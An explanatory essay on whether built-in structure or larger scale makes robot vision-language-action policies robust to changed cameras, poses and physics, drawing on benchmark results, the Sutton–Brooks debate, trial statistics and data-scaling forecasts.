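# Built-in structure versus scale in robots that meet conditions they were not trained on

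## The dispute and the terms it needs

Many robots now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller can work very well in the conditions it was trained in but badly when they change by a few centimetres or a few degrees. Researchers disagree about the remedy. One camp blames missing structure and thinks engineers should build symmetry, coordinate frames and physics into the model. The other camp expects the failures to disappear as data, computation and model size grow. Anyone with a failing robot has to choose, at least for now, between collecting more data and redesigning the system, because the two involve different work and different costs.

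Moving a robot's camera or base can make it fail at jobs it has learned. In *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) taught a UR5e, a common industrial arm, four tabletop jobs, including putting a lemon in a basket and sliding toast into a toaster. They used 50 human demonstrations per job, all with the camera and the robot's base in the same positions. The arm then succeeded in 92.5% of trials. Success fell to 60% after the team moved the camera's tripod, and to 40% after they moved the table and tripod together by about 10 cm, which is equivalent to moving the arm's base. With both changes, it fell to 30%. In almost every toaster trial with a shifted base, the gripper went to the slot's old position.

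The task had not become harder. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) took a different policy in simulation and redrew each image from the old viewpoint, using the simulator's exact depth and camera position. Success rose from 79.7% to 90.4% without retraining, which means that much of the loss came from where things appeared in the image rather than from a lack of skill.

### Policies, scale and varied training data

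A policy is the learned function that maps what a robot senses to what it does. The UR5e ran π0.5, which Brian Potter uses as his worked example in the newsletter Construction Physics. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes images, an instruction and the robot's state and outputs actions. Developers usually start from a general model that reads images and text. As ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck* explains, they then fine-tune it to produce gripper commands or joint angles, mostly on recordings of people steering robots by remote control.

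Scale means the amount of training data, the computation used for training, and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In language modelling, all three grew together. In robotics, data has lagged behind because somebody has to record it, while a laboratory can rent computation. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable public text and finds no equivalent stock for robots. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations holds 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

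Hours are also a poor measure of what a policy can learn from a dataset. A thousand demonstrations filmed from one tripod are as much data as a thousand filmed from a hundred tripods, but only the second set contains any information about moved cameras. Engineers can add such variety with little effort in two ways. Data augmentation trains the policy on transformed copies of the data, such as cropped or rotated images, so that it learns a regularity that nobody built in. If the robot's base moves, the correct action changes too, so a policy trained on copies that alter only the image learns the wrong action. Domain randomization varies a simulator's physics and appearance during training, in the hope that real conditions fall within the range. It needs no recorded demonstrations of those conditions, but a person has to choose the range.

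### Appearance, geometry and dynamics

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a robot was trained in and those it is used in. At each step, the robot's sensors turn the state of the world s into an observation o = h(s), its policy chooses an action a = π(o), and the world moves to a new state s′ = f(s, a). A shift can change the sensing h, the physics f, or the frame of reference in which the robot reads positions and executes actions.

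New lighting or a new tablecloth changes appearance. The colours in the image differ, but every object stays in the same place, both in the image and in the room. The right action is therefore the same, and a robust policy still outputs it.

A policy can't handle a change of geometry simply by ignoring it. When the camera moves, every pixel shifts, but the correct motion of the arm, measured from its base, stays the same. When the base moves, an external camera's image barely changes except where the arm is, but the correct motion does change. A policy that relies only on the image fails in both cases, because the image changes too much in the first and too little in the second. Changes of geometry are tractable because a rotation and a translation relate the old situation to the new one. Six numbers fully describe this displacement, so a system that can recover them can correct for it.

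A heavy payload, a slick floor or a worn motor changes the dynamics, so the same command produces a different motion. A single image may not show this change. The policy has to infer it from how the robot responded over the last second or so, which requires memory or a separate estimator.

Real conditions mix the three. Snow on a slope changes the colour of the ground, hides its shape and lowers its friction. Benchmarks tend to separate the three and cover them unevenly. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which perturbs a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, varies the camera, the robot's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise and the layout. It does not vary friction, mass or motor strength, so a high score is no evidence of how well a robot handles changes in dynamics.

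On that benchmark, success is much lower under changes in geometry than under changes in appearance. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one VLA, with no extra training on perturbed scenes, succeeded in 94.9% of cases with altered lighting and 94.1% with altered backgrounds, but in only 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a different starting pose. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, and there is no common unit for a dimmer lamp and a 30° camera orbit. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) likewise found lighting and visual-theme changes generally milder. It also reports 84 cases in which a policy solved the task from both the original view and the changed view but failed when the camera moved partway through, so a robot that passes a test at the new camera position may still fail if the camera is bumped during the task.

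### Why every learner has some bias

Training data do not determine a function's output on inputs they do not contain. Suppose a robot has ten on/off sensors, giving 1,024 possible readings, and must choose left or right for each one. If demonstrations show the correct choice for 1,000 readings, 24 remain. Nearly 17 million functions (2²⁴) fit every demonstration, and for any unseen reading, half of them output left and half output right. A learner that outputs an answer must therefore select among these functions using something other than the data.

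That preference is its inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey starts from Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. Even a plain neural network has an inductive bias, which comes from its wiring, training algorithm and initial parameter values, whether or not anybody planned it. Designers therefore can't avoid bias, but they can choose which one to have and how strong to make it.

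The bumped camera is an example of this. One function that fits the 50 demonstrations maps a position in the image directly to a point on the table. Another uses the visible arm to estimate where the camera is, then uses that estimate to convert image positions to table positions. Both give the same results on every demonstration from a fixed tripod, so another 5,000 from the same tripod would not distinguish them. The gripper's return to the toaster's old position suggests that training produced something close to the direct mapping.

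Built-in structure is an inductive bias that engineers add deliberately. It can be soft, making some functions more likely than others, or hard, ruling the others out. Equivariance is a hard bias under which transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly, f(gx) = g f(x). If the objects on a table turn by 90°, for example, the planned motion turns by 90° too. The learner then doesn't have to see every orientation, but the constraint rules out the correct answer when the assumed symmetry doesn't hold. If the same scene is tipped on its side, gravity still points down, so rotating the original motion with the scene doesn't give the correct motion.

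There are several places to put structure, and they suit different changes:

- The architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every point of an image, so an object that moves across the frame produces the same response in a new place.
- The coordinates. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses its motions in a local frame that depends on what it observes, where the usual design has a fixed world frame. Its largest gains on LIBERO-Plus came under changes of camera and starting pose.
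- The physics. Engineers can write down the known equations of motion and leave the network to learn only the remainder, such as friction or wind.
- The controller. A learned policy can choose a target while a conventional feedback loop drives the motors towards it and corrects for disturbances.
- The sensors. A camera on the wrist travels with the gripper, so a knock to the tripod leaves its view untouched.

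A training objective can also carry structure. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a real-robot task involving a headphone stand, in which a policy trained on several views succeeded in 5 of 30 trials from a camera position it had never seen. Adding a constraint that the policy act consistently across views of the same moment raised this to 14 of 30. The added structure improved on varied data alone, but the policy still failed in more than half of the trials.

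### Sutton, Brooks and Vedder

The best-known case for scale is Sutton's (2019) two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what they knew, which helped until progress stalled. Search and learning, which could make use of more computation, eventually overtook those methods. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method designed for the amount available today will be wrong for the amount available in a decade. Encoding knowledge also takes time away from work on methods that scale. The things he would leave out include simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries.

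Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", and most people who have to repair a robot need it to work in the short term. He also observes that modern vision networks keep convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so he does not reject all built-in structure. The essay gives no rule for deciding which kinds are acceptable.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He begins with convolution, which people designed to handle the fact that objects can appear anywhere in the frame. He claims that making a network learn this would multiply the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. He offers no measurement for that figure, and later image models have managed with much less built-in translation structure than he had in mind. His point about human work has held up better. He argues that assembling and labelling a huge training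 set builds in knowledge just as surely as designing a colour-correction stage does. The same applies to domain randomization, where the engineer who sets the range of friction values has encoded a belief about the floors the robot will meet. Brooks wants the comparison to include everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. Energy use matters for a robot that carries its own battery, and he contrasts the 2,500 watts that self-driving cars then used for computation with the 20 watts used by a human brain.

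Vedder's 2026 essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* applies Sutton's thesis to robots. He expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation of recorded behaviour first and then reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error against a score. He admits the parallel is inexact, calling the field "science rich and data poor", and he does not think imitation alone will make robots reliable. To address this, he proposes reconstructing real situations in a traditional simulator, training there, and then returning to the real robot.

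Some recent evidence supports him. ChinaTalk reports that Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling two robot arms, far above many specialist systems. That score doesn't measure how well the model would do after a knock to the camera. His plan also contains more structure than its framing suggests, since a traditional simulator computes contact and motion from equations that people wrote. Sutton himself appears to reject this approach. According to the summary of a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

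### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that structure beats scale may mean that structure replaces scale, reduces the scale required, or achieves something no amount of scale can. To make these claims easier to test, let R_s(n) and R_u(n) be the success rates under a given shift of policies with and without the added structure, after training on n demonstrations, with parameters and computation reported separately.

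The replacement claim holds that R_s at a modest n equals R_u at the largest feasible n. Supporting it requires a comparison at equal robustness that counts everything the structured system used. Li and colleagues come close to this. On the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus, their system reached 93.7% without any perturbed training data, while a rival trained on 20,000 perturbed trajectories reached 92.8%. But the two systems were built on different base models, and the structured one needed a depth camera, a prior calibration and π0.5, which was itself pretrained at large scale. Structure therefore replaced the perturbed dataset in this case, but not scale in general. A structured policy would count against the claim if its robustness leveled off below that of the large policy, or if it matched the large policy on the chosen shift but did worse on the others.

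The savings claim is more modest. It holds that the structured policy needs fewer demonstrations to reach a given success rate, though both policies keep improving with more. If so, their learning curves should be set apart horizontally, and the distance between them is the saving. Li and colleagues' system averaged 82.4% under shifts with 10 demonstrations per task, against 74.0% for the standard recipe with 50, so the saving on that benchmark is more than fivefold. The claim would be false if the curves coincided, and would hold only for small datasets if they converged. In this experiment the advantage shrank from 19.2 percentage points at 10 demonstrations to 15.7 at 20 and 13.2 at 50, but three dataset sizes over so short a range cannot show whether the gap closes. If Sutton's thesis is right, the curves eventually cross and the structured policy ends up behind, which only experiments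 with many more demonstrations could confirm.

The ceiling claim is that R_u levels off below R_s however large n becomes. A flat curve is only partial support, because no experiment reaches every n. An argument that the data lack the necessary information is stronger support. Such an argument exists for a single fixed camera, because the rival functions agree on every possible demonstration from that camera. It doesn't extend to varied viewpoints, which supply the missing information, and the 92.8% from perturbed trajectories counts against the unrestricted claim. The claim is more plausible where the user needs a guarantee. A controller with a proven bound covers every disturbance within that bound, including untested ones, which a success rate from a finite set of trials cannot do at any scale.

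## Finding out which changes break the robot

When a robot fails after being moved to another room, several things have usually changed at once. The camera may be a little higher, the table may be a different colour, the light may come from the other side, and the arm may start from a new position. Better lighting won't help if the camera's new position caused the failure. To find the cause, a tester has to restore the original conditions, measure how often the robot succeeds, and then change one thing at a time.

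### Drawing up the test

The easiest way to list possible changes is to follow the signals through the robot. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 22 changes under five headings: the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, the commands on their way to the motors, and the physical scene. Nobody would notice some of these changes by looking at the workspace. For instance, when commands reached the motors one to five steps late, seven VLAs kept on average only 48% of their normal success.

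A test should apply each change at several sizes, stated in physical units. Chen and colleagues turn and shift the camera by at most 5° and 1 cm, then 10° and 3 cm, then 15° and 5 cm. They scale the objects' mass and friction up or down by a factor of at most 1.25, then 1.5, then 2. For a real robot, the middle size should roughly match the change the owner expects in use.

Testing a change at only one strength can be misleading. Under the mildest motion blur, the models OpenVLA-OFT and TBD-VLA seemed fairly similar, keeping 60.5% and about 68% of their normal success. Under the strongest blur, TBD-VLA was still near 68%, but OpenVLA-OFT had dropped to 2.2%.

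A test of one change should keep everything else the same, including the task and the objects' starting positions. Chen and colleagues match every changed trial to an unchanged one with the same task, random seed and initial state. They report both the drop in success rate, in percentage points, and the share of normal success that remains. These two measures can rank models differently. AVA-VLA lost 45.3 points and UniVLA lost 39.3, but AVA-VLA kept a larger share of its normal success (52.3% against 50.2%) because its normal success rate was higher, at 95% compared with 79% for UniVLA.

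### The LIBERO-Plus results

The original LIBERO test has 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten. As *Afford-VLA* (2026) points out, it largely fixes the visual appearance, object layout, camera and robot starting state, so a high score shows little about what happens when any of them changes. *LIBERO-Plus* generated 14,000 altered versions of these tasks, 2,000 for each of seven factors:

- Camera: the outside camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, orbits the scene by 15° to 75°, or turns in place by 2° to 10°.
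- Robot start: the arm's joints begin at different angles. The base stays where it is, so this is not the change that defeated the UR5e.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the command with irrelevant context, indirect descriptions or extra reasoning.
- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, floor or tabletop get new textures.
- Noise: the images suffer blur, fog or the distortion of patterned glass.
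- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object sits somewhere else.

The team ran ten released or retrained models on these versions. The table gives their success rates in per cent, before the team filtered the tasks for the published benchmark.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Robot start | Noise | Layout | Light | Instruction | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
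| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 31.0 | 67.0 | 50.5 |
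| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 29.4 | 44.2 | 14.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 90.4 |

Every model scored lowest when either the camera or the robot's starting state changed. On average across the ten models, camera changes lowered scores by 62 points and changes to the starting state by 60. Noise lowered them by 40, changes to layout and light by about 30 each, instructions by 25 and background by 23. Five of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA or build on one, so these averages describe a small family of designs more than the whole field.

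Much of the variation in the camera column comes from the robot's equipment. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a wrist camera and an outside camera. LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside one, so a respectable camera score can mean that the policy had a second camera that stayed in place. When the team trained a version without the wrist view, using the same published settings, its camera score fell from 59.7% to 16.8%. Its score under changed light also fell, from 85.8% to 68.2%, but its background score hardly changed and its starting-pose score rose by 6.5 points. The team also tested models with the outside view blacked out, and three that had a wrist camera still succeeded 43.0% to 67.3% of the time.

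The layout column also combines two different results. Extra objects hardly affected several models, but their success dropped sharply when the target moved. They had apparently learned to ignore clutter while still relying on where the target used to be.

A small drop in success can also mean that the policy makes little use of an input, rather than that it is robust to changes in it. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by only 15.6 points. The team then gave it a blank instruction, and on one suite its success barely changed. When they named a different object from the same scene, success fell almost to zero. Told to fetch the butter, the robot still picked up the alphabet soup, the object from the original task. Any test in which the right action stays the same needs a companion test in which it changes, because a policy that ignores the input will pass the first.

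Even so, OpenVLA-OFT doesn't ignore text altogether. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cut its success rate to 0.5% of the normal level. Unfamiliar wording can evidently disrupt a policy even if it makes little use of what the words mean.

### Two changes together

Real changes often come in combination, so LIBERO-Plus also applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Let s₀ be the success rate with nothing changed, s₁ and s₂ the rates under each change alone, and s₁₂ the rate under both. If each change cuts success by its own factor regardless of the other, then

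s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀.

LIBERO-Plus uses the covariance of the two changes among successful trials, which is negative exactly when s₁₂ is below this value. The model succeeded in 85.75% of trials with only a new background and 57.30% with only a moved camera. With its usual success rate of 97.1% as s₀, the formula predicts 50.6% success when both changes are made. The measured rate was 37.7%, which is also below the 46% obtained by subtracting both losses from 97.1%.

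All fifteen pairs scored below the prediction, and twelve of the gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level. Multiplying single-factor scores therefore overestimates how well a robot will handle both changes at once. Testing every pair on a physical robot is rarely practical, so it makes sense to test pairs with a common cause, such as a move to another room, which changes both the camera and the background.

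### Later tests of newer models

The published benchmark keeps 10,030 of the 14,000 versions. The team removed those that all or most of its models solved and balanced the rest. This left 1,599 camera versions and 1,076 background versions, so the team probably filtered the background versions more heavily. If so, the published set understates the gap between the two.

*RoboSeed* tested ABot-M0, a newer VLA trained only on ordinary LIBERO data, on this set. It succeeded on 96.75% of the unchanged tasks and 80.03% of the altered ones. In the original study, the best model with no training on altered scenes succeeded on 69.6% of the altered tasks. Changes to the robot's starting state were hardest for ABot-M0, followed by camera changes, and background and lighting changes did the least harm, as the scores quoted earlier showed. Success rates for changes to layout (79.08%), instructions (83.86%)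 and noise (90.19%) were in between.

Models differ in which of the two weak factors is worse. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, report scores of 48.7% for the camera and 63.4% for the robot's start, the reverse of RoboSeed's order. A second version, trained on several benchmarks together, scored 52.5% and 64.3%. These two factors still had the lowest scores in both versions. The pattern now holds across several generations of model, so the weakness is not limited to the 2025 systems.

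### From a weak score to its cause

LIBERO-Plus attributes the low scores under camera and starting-pose changes to a poor understanding of spatial geometry and of the arm's own movement. Even if that is right, the scores alone don't show that the network needs a geometric component.

*RoboSeed* is cautious about comparing categories because nobody has matched the sizes of the changes. A camera that orbits by 75° sees the scene almost from the side, while a new tabletop texture leaves every object where it was. The benchmark's five difficulty levels don't solve this, because they count how many of four reference models failed and don't measure the physical size of a change. The ranking also changes with the ranges tested. When Chen and colleagues moved the camera by no more than 15° and 5 cm, the two most damaging changes were covering 10% to 40% of the image, which cut success to 33% of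 its normal rate, and errors in the reported gripper position, which cut it to 39%. Someone deciding what to repair first would do better to take each range from the robot's own workplace and weight each loss by how often the change occurs there.

The training data may also explain this. As with the fixed tripod, a network trained on demonstrations from one camera position can fit them without learning the geometry. But the ordinary LIBERO data also vary little in lighting and background, and policies handle changes in those much better. Pretraining may account for the difference. Photographs from the web show objects in many kinds of light and surroundings, but they contain no robot actions, so a policy can't learn from them how its motion should relate to a new view.

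LIBERO-Plus partly tests this by retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories that varied the camera, light, background, noise, instructions and surrounding clutter, but not the robot's starting pose. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while success under changes to the starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Varied data therefore removed most of the weakness to camera changes without any new geometric component.

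The camera was easy to include partly because of how the team collected that data. They replayed recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the successes. This works when only the outside camera moves, since the correct motion is unchanged, but a recording that begins from one arm pose is generally wrong for another. The training views differed from the test views by only 5° of orbit, so the result is weak evidence about views far from any in training.

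There is also evidence that a geometric component isn't enough. ABot-M0 has one, a separate network called VGGT that supplies geometric features from the images, but its two weakest factors were still the camera and the starting pose. RoboSeed didn't test the model without VGGT, so the component may have helped a good deal. Still, low geometric scores don't prove that an architecture lacks geometry. Comparing π0 with π0-fast raises a similar doubt. π0-fast, a variant that encodes actions as compressed tokens, scored 66.4% under camera changes against 15.8% for π0, though an action encoding seems an unlikely source of knowledge about viewpoints.

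Changes in starting pose may break the policy because it learned to rely on particular joint readings. StarVLA-α, which doesn't receive these readings, scored 63.4% on the published set, against 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. This comparison is only suggestive, since the two models differ in many other ways. Training the same model with and without joint readings would test the explanation properly.

The test results are most useful for choosing such experiments. If redrawing the image from the old viewpoint restores success, as it largely did for the policy in HOMEWARD, the skill is intact and the change in viewpoint caused the failure. If the gripper keeps returning to an object's former position, the policy has memorised that position. Either finding narrows down the possible repairs far more than a low score does.

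### Policies that look equal until something changes

Tests under the training conditions can't distinguish between policies that differ only under other conditions. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described this problem as underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions but behave differently elsewhere. They retrained the same networks, changing only the random seed. The resulting models scored nearly the same on held-out data but diverged under stress tests. In one of these tests, networks that graded eye disease received images from a type of camera not used in training.

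This is a practical consequence of the earlier point that many functions fit the same demonstrations. The seed, rather than a deliberate choice, determined which function the robot learned, because it set the initial parameters and the order of the data.

Benchmarks show that robot models with similar scores in ordinary conditions can differ much more when conditions change. In Chen and colleagues' test, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95% of unchanged trials, but averaged 57.4% and 49.7%, respectively, across all changes. In the LIBERO-Plus table, π0 and UniVLA scored one point apart in ordinary conditions. With noisy images, π0 scored 79.4% and UniVLA 25.3%, but from new starting poses, π0 scored 6.6% and UniVLA 50.3%.

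The members of each pair differ in architecture and training, so these pairs are weaker evidence than D'Amour's repeated runs. They don't show how much two robot policies trained with the same recipe would differ. If an engineer trains one policy with an added structure and one without, part of any difference in robustness may therefore come from the random seeds. Separating the effect of the structure from that of the seeds requires several training runs of each version. The robot's owner should choose among the finished policies by their scores under the expected changes.

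### How many trials are enough

Simulators can run thousands of trials, but on a physical robot somebody has to reset the scene after each one, so researchers often settle for 20 trials per condition. Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials normally and in 14 of 20 after its camera moves. With so few trials, even this drop from 90% to 70% could easily be due to chance.

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For small samples the Wilson interval works better than the textbook formula, which can give limits above 100%. With an observed rate p in n trials, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

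[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 18 of 20 this gives about 70% to 97%, and for 14 of 20 about 48% to 85%. A matching 95% interval for the loss runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 43, so the experiment doesn't show whether the camera did any harm.

However, overlap alone is not a reliable guide, so it is better to test the difference statistically than to compare two error bars by eye. In the headphone-stand experiment described earlier, one policy succeeded in 5 of 30 trials and the other in 14 of 30. Their Wilson intervals, 7–34% and 30–64%, overlap slightly. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a probability of about 2.5% for a difference at least this unlikely if the policies were equally good. For 18 and 14 successes out of 20, the probability is 24%.

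Choosing the number of trials in advance avoids most of this trouble. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in success rate from 90% to 70%, a tester needs about 62 trials in each condition. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes about 200, which is also the number Chen and colleagues ran at each severity.

Matching the trials can reduce the number needed. The tester puts the objects in the same positions before and after the change and counts only the positions where the outcome differs. If the change has no effect, successes should turn into failures about as often as the reverse. If all the differences are successes that became failures, the tester needs at least six of them to reach the 5% significance level in a two-sided test.

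Large simulated tests have subtler problems. RoboSeed's 942 successes in 1,550 starting-pose trials give an interval of 58% to 63% for the success rate. That interval is too narrow because the trials are variations on 40 tasks, and a policy that struggles with one version of a task will probably struggle with others. RoboSeed also ran each version once, which is enough to estimate an average over many versions but not to measure how reliably the robot handles any one of them.

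Testing many changes also produces false alarms. Chen and colleagues' 22 changes at three severities make 66 comparisons. If none of the changes had any effect, about three comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. A surprising weakness in one comparison is worth confirming with new trials before anyone redesigns the robot to fix it.

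## Testing whether more data or a larger model would fix the failure

Suppose testing has shown that a robot fails mainly when its camera moves. The owner could record another thousand demonstrations or pay to train a larger model, but either is a gamble without some idea of how much it would help. A scaling law can provide a forecast. It is a fitted power law that relates error to data, computation or parameters. For data it has the form

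E(n) = A n^(−α),

where E is the failure rate, n is the number of demonstrations, and A and α are constants fitted to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log n, so the points should fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent α is the steepness of that line.

### Drawing the curve

To plot the failure rate against the amount of data, an engineer trains the same policy on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data, then measures how often each version fails with the camera moved. The ordinary test can't replace this measurement, because its failure rate can fall with every batch of demonstrations while the failure rate with the camera moved stays the same.

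Two hypothetical robots show how much the exponent α matters. Over two doublings of the training data, the first robot's failure rate with a moved camera falls from 40% to 28% to 20%. Four times the data has halved its failures, so α is 0.5. Cutting the rate tenfold, from 20% to 2%, would take 10^(1/0.5), or 100, times the largest dataset. Collecting that much data would be expensive but conceivable. Over the same two doublings, the second robot's failure rate falls from 40% to 39% to 38%, so α is about 0.037. Reaching even 20% would take (38/20)^(1/0.037), or more than 30 million, times the largest dataset.

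Such forecasts are less certain than they look, because the three data points fit more than one curve. The figures 40, 28 and 20 also lie exactly on the curve 4 + 36n^(−0.585), where n is the amount of data as a multiple of the smallest dataset. That curve never drops below 4%, so if it is the right one, no amount of data would get the robot to 2%.

Chance in the trials adds more uncertainty. With 200 trials at each size, the 95% interval for the steep exponent runs from about 0.27 to 0.73, so the robot might need anywhere from 23 to almost 6,000 times more data. For the nearly flat curve, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.21, and at the upper end a twentyfold increase would be enough. The most efficient way to narrow these intervals is to use a wider range of dataset sizes. If the largest set is 64 times the smallest instead of four times, the interval for the flat curve shrinks to about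 a third of its width. Narrowing it that much without widening the range would take roughly nine times as many trials.

A scaling law for failures has to be measured in robot trials, because a policy that predicts recorded human actions more accurately can still perform worse on a robot. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared this prediction error with scores from real robots. In one experiment the two tracked each other almost perfectly. Another experiment adapted a pretrained vision network by adjusting either all of its parameters or only a small add-on. The add-on version had the lower prediction error (0.0049 against 0.006) but scored 0.72 on the robot, against 0.90 for the fully adjusted version.

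Engineers also need to separate the effects of data, computation and parameters. Lin and colleagues trained on their largest dataset for 500,000 steps and their smallest for 53,000, so that every policy could finish learning. That was sensible, but it means computation also rises roughly ninefold along their data curves.

### What a flat curve means

If adding demonstrations doesn't improve performance under the new conditions, the cause could be the data or the model. The demonstrations may lack the relevant variation, for example because they were all filmed from one camera position, and the robot then needs different data. If the demonstrations do contain that variation, the model may lack the structure to use it and have to be changed.

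A model that is too small can show the same pattern. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a company announcement from November 2025, describes models with 1 billion parameters that stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. If a larger model is affordable, the test is worth repeating with one before redesigning anything.

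Two checks help to separate missing variation from missing structure.

The varied-data check replaces some ordinary demonstrations with ones that vary only the suspect factor. The total stays the same, so any improvement comes from variety rather than volume. The new values should fall on both sides of those in the test, because a policy trained with the camera turned by up to 5° may still fail at 30°. If the failure rate drops, the old data lacked variation. LIBERO-Plus came close to this check when it retrained OpenVLA-OFT, but it varied several factors at once, so the result doesn't show how much the camera variation helped on its own.

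The true-value check gives the model the missing quantity directly, such as the camera's position or the weight of a payload. An engineer can read the exact value from a simulator or measure it on a real robot. Adding the value as an input isn't enough if it was constant during training, because the network won't have learned how to use it. The engineer must either retrain with varied values or use the value in a known formula, as Lyu and colleagues did with their redrawn images.

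If the failure disappears, the policy can do the job once it has the quantity, but it lacks a way to get it, such as a sensor, an estimator or a built-in calculation. If the failure remains, the cause is probably elsewhere. The demonstrations may never show the motion the new situation requires, or the motors may be too weak to produce it.

The case for added structure is strongest when varied data leaves the failure rate unchanged but giving the policy the true value of the relevant quantity removes the failure. Even then, a much larger model might learn to extract that quantity. If scale and added structure both fix the failure, the choice depends on which takes fewer resources. A second scaling curve for a policy with built-in structure, such as a symmetric network, shows how many demonstrations the structure would save.

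### Forecasting the value of new data

In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) turned the varied-data check into a way to plan data collection. They start with a dataset in which each demonstration varies at most one factor, such as the lighting, the table height or the camera's position. For each factor, or pair of factors, they remove its demonstrations, put them back in steps, and train a new policy at each step. About four dataset sizes are usually enough to fit a power law. They then extend each curve to predict what more demonstrations of that kind would achieve. Fitting the curves requires no new recordings.

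The team tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 extra demonstrations to allocate. Using the steepest curve to decide which data to add gave an average success rate of 66.9%. Devoting all the demonstrations to the factor with the lowest success rate gave 58.5%, and spreading them evenly gave 55.4%. The factor with the worst score in a robustness test is therefore not always the best one to collect more data for. More data may do little to fix the failures it causes, while data for another factor may improve results across all factors.

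Zha and colleagues also tried the forecasting method on a real robot arm that had to put a computer mouse in a drawer, using π0, a predecessor of π0.5. They fitted the curve for table texture and lighting on up to 60 demonstrations, and report that it predicted success rates at 80 and 160 demonstrations almost perfectly. But they ran only about 15 trials per policy, and ten successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate from 42% to 85%, so the close match is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate. They acknowledge that the forecasts become less precise for large additions of data.

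Their results also include a flat curve, where adding more variations in the robot's and objects' positions brought little improvement. The team takes this as a sign that the original data already covered those variations well. That is plausible, since the curves measure overall success and position errors may already have been rare. However, the curve would also be flat if the model couldn't use the extra positions, and the true-value check would help tell the two explanations apart.

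### Variety and volume

Lin and colleagues have done the most careful public study so far of data scaling on real robots. They recorded over 40,000 human demonstrations with a handheld gripper and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. For tasks such as pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, they trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 places, then tested them in eight new ones. Testers scored each step without knowing which policy was running. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law as the number of training places increased, and also as the number of training objects increased.

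Scores followed no such law as the number of demonstrations grew. With 16 places and four objects in each, the team varied the total number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400, and scores stopped rising at about 800. When every place had its own object, about 50 demonstrations for each place-object pair were enough. The team then tried this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in places that were not in the training data.

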